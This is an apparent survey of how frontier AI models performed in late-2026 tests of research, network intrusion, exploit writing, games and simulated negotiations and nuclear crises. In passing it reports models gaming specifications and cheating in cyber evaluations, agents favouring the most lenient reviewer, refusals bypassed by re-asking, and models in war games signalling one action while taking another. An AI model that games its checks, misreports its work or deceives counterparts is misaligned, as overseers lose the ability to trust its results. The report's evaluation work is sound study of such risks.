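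Accounts of the update conflict on whether the number of useful designs was zero, so the figure supports only weak conclusions. A failed design is also weak evidence of poor judgement without a comparison to people. Even METR, which specialises in building tests, had to remove or redefine 55 of the 170 tasks in its own first suite.

Models may lag here because reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded, depends on checking results quickly. Code and mathematics allow this, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then people may disagree.

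### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, tested research judgement more directly in July 2026. In their method, shadow evaluation, an agent works on the main question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the result. The agent cannot have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

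The team took its questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for graphics chips and open access to the web. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents read the literature, set up the computing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers without human help. The original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. Most human submissions to NeurIPS are also rejected, but scores this low mean that the reviewers saw little of value. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

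The researchers then spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. Their findings, reported in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, are more informative than the scores. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When several review tools disagreed, the agents gave the most weight to the most lenient one.

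The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 each was given, although the instructions encouraged them to use the budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours early. A larger budget would probably not have helped, since both left more than half unspent. A better harness might have helped, since part of the failure was that the agents neglected explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. The team also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions and got similar results.

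Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges both biases, but they are unlikely to explain the unspent money or the abandoned hypotheses, which are in the logs. The date is a bigger limitation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models by November and no shadow evaluation of those models had appeared.

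In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test that gave agents a clearer target. They had 3,000 GPU-hours, or one graphics chip running for 125 days, to reproduce a training method they had not seen. The best agent reportedly achieved about 35% of the improvement that the human researchers had. The agents could measure whether a change helped, which those in the shadow evaluations often could not, but they still had to come up with the idea. The result is respectable, but it doesn't mean that the agent would find one new method in three, since small, familiar adjustments might have produced all of the gain.

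### Kernels and speed records

Agents do best when the target is a number and each attempt takes seconds or minutes. The clearest example is writing kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip. The same operation can run much faster or slower depending on how the kernel moves data through the chip's memory, so companies pay specialists to tune kernels by hand. A kernel is simple to check by comparing its output with that of a slow but correct version and then timing it.

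In 2024, an agent working on RE-Bench wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts METR had recruited. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a system that continues to train a model while it works on a problem, improved on the best human versions of a kernel used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the engineers who had set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". This result is superhuman in the strict sense, but it was achieved by a specialised system on one narrow problem.

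The NanoGPT speedrun is a broader test, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Four of the records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR (2026) judged these contributions relatively shallow, and at least two of them were improvements to kernels. By comparison, Muon, a human contribution from October 2024, came from original research. This new method for updating a model's weights during training cut the time by 21% in one step.

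METR later compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and human researchers using an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and humans are better value above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed around 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. It then had six models try to improve on a recent record with up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, people would have gained 4% for $10,000.

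METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain. It rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Even so, the pattern of agents making easy improvements quickly and then stalling matches METR's 2024 RE-Bench results. In that study, agents tested solutions over ten times faster than the experts, but the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours in total.

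Newer models may make progress for longer before they stall. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which models try to train an image classifier faster while keeping its accuracy at 94%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds, so the experimenters gave them an easier starting point of 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it was also the most inclined to exploit the wording of the rules, which is a risk of telling an agent to minimise a number.

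### What the suites can show about AI development

A longer horizon is good evidence that agents can take over more of the engineering in an AI company when somebody specifies the work and a program can check it, as is the case for a large part of the job. But passing the check is not always enough. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems. METR (2026) also notes that the few high-quality tests of AI research mostly lack a human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. Many of their problems resemble textbook exercises, and an agent that solves those may still be unable to improve on a leading company's highly tuned methods.

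Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's chart badly misrepresents what agents can do in real research. He relies mainly on the companies' own data. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, which suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours rather than a working week.

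Much of the gap may come from the unit of measurement. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a newcomer, and it found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, 40 hours of a newcomer's work would take an insider about two to eight hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, the two results are roughly compatible. Naam is still right that forecasters cannot read the length of a real research project directly off the chart. A project that would take an experienced team a month may count as several months of work by METR's measure, and it also includes the choices that the agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong on their first day.

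## Attacks on simulated networks, and contests with human hackers

Hacking, like programming, gives an agent clear feedback, because an attempt to get into a machine usually either works or fails. A serious attack also takes planning over many steps, and the target may have people trying to stop it. In 2026, the best agents became able to carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. There is much less evidence on whether they can beat alert defenders or the best human hackers.

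### Stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually begins by finding out what a network contains and getting access to one machine, for instance with a stolen password. That machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder tries to gain more rights on it and move to other machines, until they get an account that controls what they came for. They can then copy data or lock and damage systems. Throughout, they have to avoid setting off alarms or finish before anyone responds.

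Early tests of AI hacking mostly covered single steps. In capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, for example, the contestant breaks into a small program or website to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, at first adapted public CTF challenges. It then began building its own cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included the monitoring that real attackers face (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

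Even a low failure rate at each step makes a long attack hard to complete. An agent that succeeded at each step 90% of the time, with no retries, would finish a 32-step attack in 3% of runs (0.9^32). To finish half of its runs, it would need a success rate of about 98% per step. Agents can often retry a failed step, which lowers the success rate they need, but only if they can notice and repair their mistakes.

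### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and simulates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The designers placed weaknesses along a route to the goal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. As with METR's longest tasks, this time is an estimate, so The Last Ones has no measured human baseline.

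In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The table combines the results in Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* with results from AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
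| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance, but the change from no model finishing to several finishing is harder to explain that way. By the summer, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones on average, so it was no longer useful for comparing the best models.

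AISI also has a set of tasks that each test one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest group and Mythos on 68.6%. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of these tasks in 10 minutes 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. That would make GPT-5.5 about 70 times as fast, though AISI presumably picked out this task because it was striking.

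### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with no planted attack route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Two models did, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls a rapid advance since April.

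Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are in separate domains, each with its own accounts and administrators. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, but gave them no hints and no internet access.

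GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts but might still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. However, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could get through most of The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, is far too large to be luck.

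AISI observed the successful models forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The models also drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent could succeed on The Last Ones by recognising planted weaknesses, whereas Zero Energy required something closer to research. Even there, the agent could check every idea within minutes.

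The token limit also mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's standard limit on its narrow tasks had been 2.5 million per attempt, which would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through. Another AISI study, summarised on AISI's blog, found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Some earlier hacking attempts by AI may therefore have failed because their token limits were too low.

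### How the test differed from a real attack

The most important omission was a human defender to watch and respond to the alerts from Zero Energy's automated protections. A run of 15 hours would give a good security team plenty of time to notice an intruder and cut off the affected machines. There is also some evidence that the newer models are no better at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Sol scored 85%. Better stealth therefore probably doesn't explain why Astra solved Zero Energy when Sol could not.

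A misconfigured router also gave the models an unintended head start. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". Security teams often deliberately test networks from such a position because they assume somebody will eventually get in. The result is therefore reasonable evidence about the later stages of an intrusion but weak evidence about the first. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.

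AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations by July 2026, though it is hard to decide whether a model cheats when it uses an unintended opening in a range. Reading the answer from the scoring program is cheating because the model has not hacked anything, but a model that gets through a badly configured router has done what a real attacker would do.

AISI turned off a group of Windows features that shield login secrets from the rest of the operating system, because they worked badly in the simulation. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move between machines, so a network with these features on might be considerably harder to take over. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, which probably matters less because many real organisations are months behind on updates.

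The network's size and design make it hard to compare with real ones, because it was easier to attack in some ways and harder in others. Everything ran on the company's own premises, so the models did not have to defeat the cloud services that most organisations now use to check who is logging in. But the network also had no careless users or forgotten old systems, which are often an attacker's easiest way in.

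Finally, AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. In OpenAI's own tests, people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The safeguards are a real obstacle for the public, because an attack on the scale of Zero Energy would need a long series of requests to get through, on an account that OpenAI can monitor and close.

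AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the models' results, and it regards its findings as a minimum. It did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, who could supply the judgement the models lack.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, had helped review the range's security design. In its 2026 annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. After Zero Energy, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their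 own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

Haigh also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The two claims are consistent if many organisations have weak protections and nobody watching their networks. For those organisations, the lack of a defender in Zero Energy is fairly realistic.

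### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Automated tests can measure exploit-writing with far fewer resources than a range needs to measure a whole attack. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and requires it to develop a working exploit from start to finish, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

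OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The newer flaws may be more difficult, but descriptions of old flaws, and sometimes working exploits for them, are all over the internet, so the model's training data may have included many of the original problems. The 39% is a better guide to what it can do with a flaw it has never seen. That is still high, because defenders need time to install an update after a flaw becomes public, and an attacker who can quickly exploit even a third of new flaws has many to choose from.

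OpenAI considers results like these when it assigns risk levels to its models. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can develop exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely resembles the second condition, except that the target was simulated and undefended.

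"Hardened" is a loose term, however. AISI uses it for Zero Energy, while Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible if Irregular's targets had protections that Zero Energy lacked. Together they suggest that the model could defeat good ordinary security in a laboratory, and that the strongest defences still held in at least one evaluator's tests.

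### Contests with human hackers

None of these tests put people and models on the same problem. Several contests did so in 2025, with much older models.

In the spring of 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a CTF contest in which AI teams competed with 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and performed about as well as the humans on simple, one-step problems, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. This is the organiser's account, from an announcement of a product for testing people and AI side by side.

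Petrov and Volkov (2025), who organised the AI entries, report in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* that the best AI team reached the top 5% in that contest and the top 10% in a larger one with about 8,000 teams. Both contests attracted many amateurs, so these rankings are well above the average entrant's but do not show parity with elite hackers. "Elite" here means the few teams at the top of the table and, more generally, those that qualify for the finals of invitation-level events such as DEF CON's. Petrov and Volkov also estimated that agents could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to an hour.

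In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues hired ten penetration testers, people whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. They compared the testers with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new harness in which one agent directs several others working in parallel. The testers and the AI systems all worked on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

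ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Most existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, even though some ran on similar models. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage therefore came from its harness. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional.

The best tester still beat every agent. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs it had to operate by clicking on a screen, which matches the short horizons METR found for that kind of work. Ten testers are also too few to represent the profession, let alone its best members. The university knew about the test, so the study didn't measure whether the participants could have found weaknesses without being noticed.

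Bug-bounty rankings cover far more people. On bug-bounty platforms, companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their products and pay for valid reports. In June 2025, an automated system from the start-up XBOW reached first place on the American leaderboard of HackerOne, one of the largest platforms. The competition included full-time professionals, but the ranking depends heavily on the number of valid reports, and a machine can examine many more products than a person can. XBOW's staff also reviewed the findings before submitting them. First place showed that the system was highly productive, but not that it could find the flaws found by the most skilled hackers, who may spend months on a single target or never use the platform.

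DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven automated systems searched large software projects for flaws that the organisers had planted and tried to repair them. Together they found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37%. The contest measured progress in automation, but it is of limited use for comparing AI with human hackers because there were no human contestants. The elite hackers involved were on the teams that built the systems.

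All of these results predate Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, AISI estimated that frontier models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time had been eight months. At the faster rate, the horizon would have grown about sixteenfold between the Hack The Box contest and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of its trends.

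The human lead on multi-step problems in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that humans still lead at the end of 2026. The newer models are clearly faster and cheaper than professionals at many tasks. But no elite team has attempted the same simulated networks under the same conditions, so the models' results there don't show that they are superhuman at hacking.

### The lag of open-weight models

The companies behind Astra and Mythos control who can use them, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. A leading company's restrictions can therefore delay wider access to a capability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

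AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, possibly because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was close to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell well short of it on the range. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

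Open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although more attempts don't help if the model always stalls at the same step. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

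Epoch AI reached a similar figure by a different method, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, which implies that open-weight models lag by six to seven months. Epoch counts back from October, while AISI compares release dates, so Epoch's method gives a slightly longer lag for the same model. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

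Based on AISI's work, Haigh expects open models to have hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, which assumes that their lag will stay about the same. AISI cautions that its measurements cannot be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index and 11 below GPT-6 Astra.

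## Games, crisis simulations and negotiations

The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no human defenders, so the agents never had to outwit anyone. Outwitting an opponent requires strategic reasoning, which means planning ahead, working out what opponents know and will do, deceiving or cooperating with them as the situation requires, and adapting to unfamiliar rules. By late 2026, frontier models had become good at planning and at working out new games. There was much less evidence on how they would do against skilled human opponents.

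### Specialised champions

Computers beat the best humans at several strategy games years before today's chatbots existed. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. In 2017, programs beat top professionals at two-player poker, in which players cannot see each other's cards. Each of these programs could play only the game it was built for.

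The board game Diplomacy also requires conversation. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. They need allies to win, but nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022, Meta's CICERO played 40 games against people in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. CICERO's planning program, trained on Diplomacy, predicted what each player would do and chose the moves, and a language model wrote messages to suit the plan. CICERO's opponents were league players with five minutes per turn, so the result doesn't show that it could beat the world's best.

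A general language model has no such planning program. It learned mainly from text, and it reads the rules and the position much as a person would. Its skill at a game is therefore better evidence of how AI would perform in situations that nobody can simulate millions of times for practice, which include most of politics and business. The model's own skill hardly matters for winning at chess, because an agent with a computer can run a chess program.

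### Chess, Werewolf and poker

Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science contests, ranks general models at several games in its Game Arena. In the first chess ranking, in 2025, models received the position as text, had no tools and played at least 40 games against each rival, according to Chessdom. They played "not very well", according to the launch announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking and had improved significantly on the previous Gemini generation.

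The ranking cannot show how these models compare with people, because only models play in it. Elo predictions depend on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. To anchor the scale, the models would have to play rated humans or programs with known ratings.

The same two models led Game Arena's ranking for Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them through discussion and voting. Models play both sides, so the game tests both lying and detecting lies. Kelly writes that the leading models noticed when a player's votes contradicted what that player had said publicly, and used this to win over their teammates. Here too, the opponents were other models, and people may not share their weaknesses.

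A win against other models can be weak evidence of skill. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day poker tournament against eight other chatbots, but most entrants struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a much stronger opponent, GTO Wizard's own superhuman poker program. The researchers work for the company, which sells poker training. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em without tools, and the scoring removed most of the luck of the cards. The table gives the average result in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

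| Player | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136 |
| GPT-4o | −65 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Slumbot, champion program of 2018 | −19 |
| GPT-5.4 | −18 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16 |

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, GPT-4o did no better than a player who folds every hand, while the best models of early 2026 lost at about the same rate as a former champion program. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL*, a page of collected results, suggests that GPT-5.5 had reduced the loss to about 13 by May. An add-on called PokerSkill apparently reduced it to about 6, although the add-on's rules alone, without a language model, also lost about 13.

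No humans took this test. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but presumably against their usual opponents, so that figure cannot be compared with the models' losses.

Some of the models' errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, and carried the mistake through the rest of the hand. Before the shared cards appeared, it also re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know to fold. Strong players sometimes re-raise with weaker hands to be less predictable.

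The test doesn't fully penalise that weakness, because GTO Wizard's program plays close to a perfect fixed strategy and doesn't adjust to its opponent. In the same way, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. An expert who studied GPT-5.3's habits might therefore win more from it than the program did.

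### Learning an unfamiliar game

Models' training data includes a great deal about chess and poker, so unfamiliar games are a fairer test of adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. At its launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, according to R&D World. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

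*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains the difference. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and during a game the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations with OpenAI's own method.

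The gap therefore mostly reflects how much worse Astra does when it has to rely on its notes. Under the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. Astra could solve nearly all of the games, but it often failed to write down what it would need later. The 62.7% is the right number for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% is a better guide to what it can do with OpenAI's software around it. Comparing 99.9% with March's 0.50% would count the harness's contribution as an improvement in the model.

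Astra's notes resembled a private programming language. In a game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning three changes to make in that order. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline is the median for people who completed each level, from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Astra therefore did well against ordinary people, but this comparison doesn't show how it would do against the best puzzle solvers. The games also have fixed rules and no opponent that changes its strategy to beat the player.

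Planning is harder in longer games such as Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. The player builds a deck during a long series of fights, so a poor choice may prove fatal only much later. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

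Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and the models have memorised a lot about it, so the experimenters also used its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. That setting is easier than the original game's hardest. Memorised advice therefore cannot explain all of the models' success, but they were far behind the best humans on both games.

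Epoch AI also tested whether models improve with practice. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, 10 or 30 times. They could take notes but hardly improved. Players lose cards from their deck through "fatigue", and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also kept using similar decks, although they had many unscored games in which to experiment.

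That finding was out of date in less than three months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models outperformed the median human on average once GPT-6 Astra came out, and they occasionally matched the top human. Claude Opus 5.5 completed up to five more of the 21 objectives when it had ten games instead of two, and other frontier models completed two or three more. Epoch recruited 15 people through its staff's personal and professional networks, and 13 finished. They played under nearly the same conditions as the models and received $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. This is a rare comparison of people and models learning the same new game, but 13 people recruited this way don't represent expert strategists.

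Some of Astra's lead came from a single card that let it avoid most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. The best human had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card to measure broader skill.

### Cooperation and bargaining

In most negotiations, both sides can gain from a deal but each can also gain by cheating. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this. With the usual scoring, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that the opponent cooperates until someone cheats it and never again afterwards, and that after each round the game continues with probability w. The expected totals are:

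always cooperate: 3 / (1 − w)

cheat from now on: 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when w is 1/2 or more. In a round that both players know to be the last, w is zero and cheating is always better. A good negotiator therefore has to judge how long a relationship will last as well as whom to trust.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises tournaments of this game that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous among hostile opponents. Claude was more flexible. In their written explanations, the models considered how long the game would last and what the opponent was doing.

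These differences may reflect how companies trained the models to behave more than how well the models can reason. A model that is too trusting by default might bargain much harder if its user told it to. The tournaments also left out much of real bargaining, such as discovering what the other side values and designing a deal around it. CICERO's games included more of this, and its opponents were people, but CICERO relied on a separate planning program, so its results are a poor guide to what a general model would do alone.

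### Nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. The models were far from the strongest of late 2026, and Sonnet 4 was already dated when Payne published.

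On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
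|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

The won–lost columns exclude games between copies of the same model. Claude was the best player in games without a deadline. It usually kept its word when little was at stake, but acted more aggressively than it had announced once the crisis became serious. Its opponents had a record of this pattern but failed to adapt to it. GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game without a deadline, but it became much more aggressive when a deadline was close.

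One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how this happened. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced nuclear posturing and carried it out. On turn 18, it announced a more serious nuclear step but carried out only a conventional operation. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 regularly announced more than it carried out and that it feared Gemini's much larger nuclear arsenal, so for turn 19 Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple nuclear strikes on military targets, which it described as "controlled but decisive" and meant to force a halt before turn 20. An accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

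Gemini's prediction was reasonable given the earlier turns, but it did not account for the deadline. In Payne's interpretation, GPT-5.2 exploited a reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The explanation he quotes mentions the deadline but no plan to mislead, and on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose what it had signalled. Its success may therefore have come more from a late change of behaviour than from a long deception.

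Both sides made nuclear threats or went on nuclear alert in 95% of the games. The figure in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to these threats and alerts, not to the use of nuclear weapons. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

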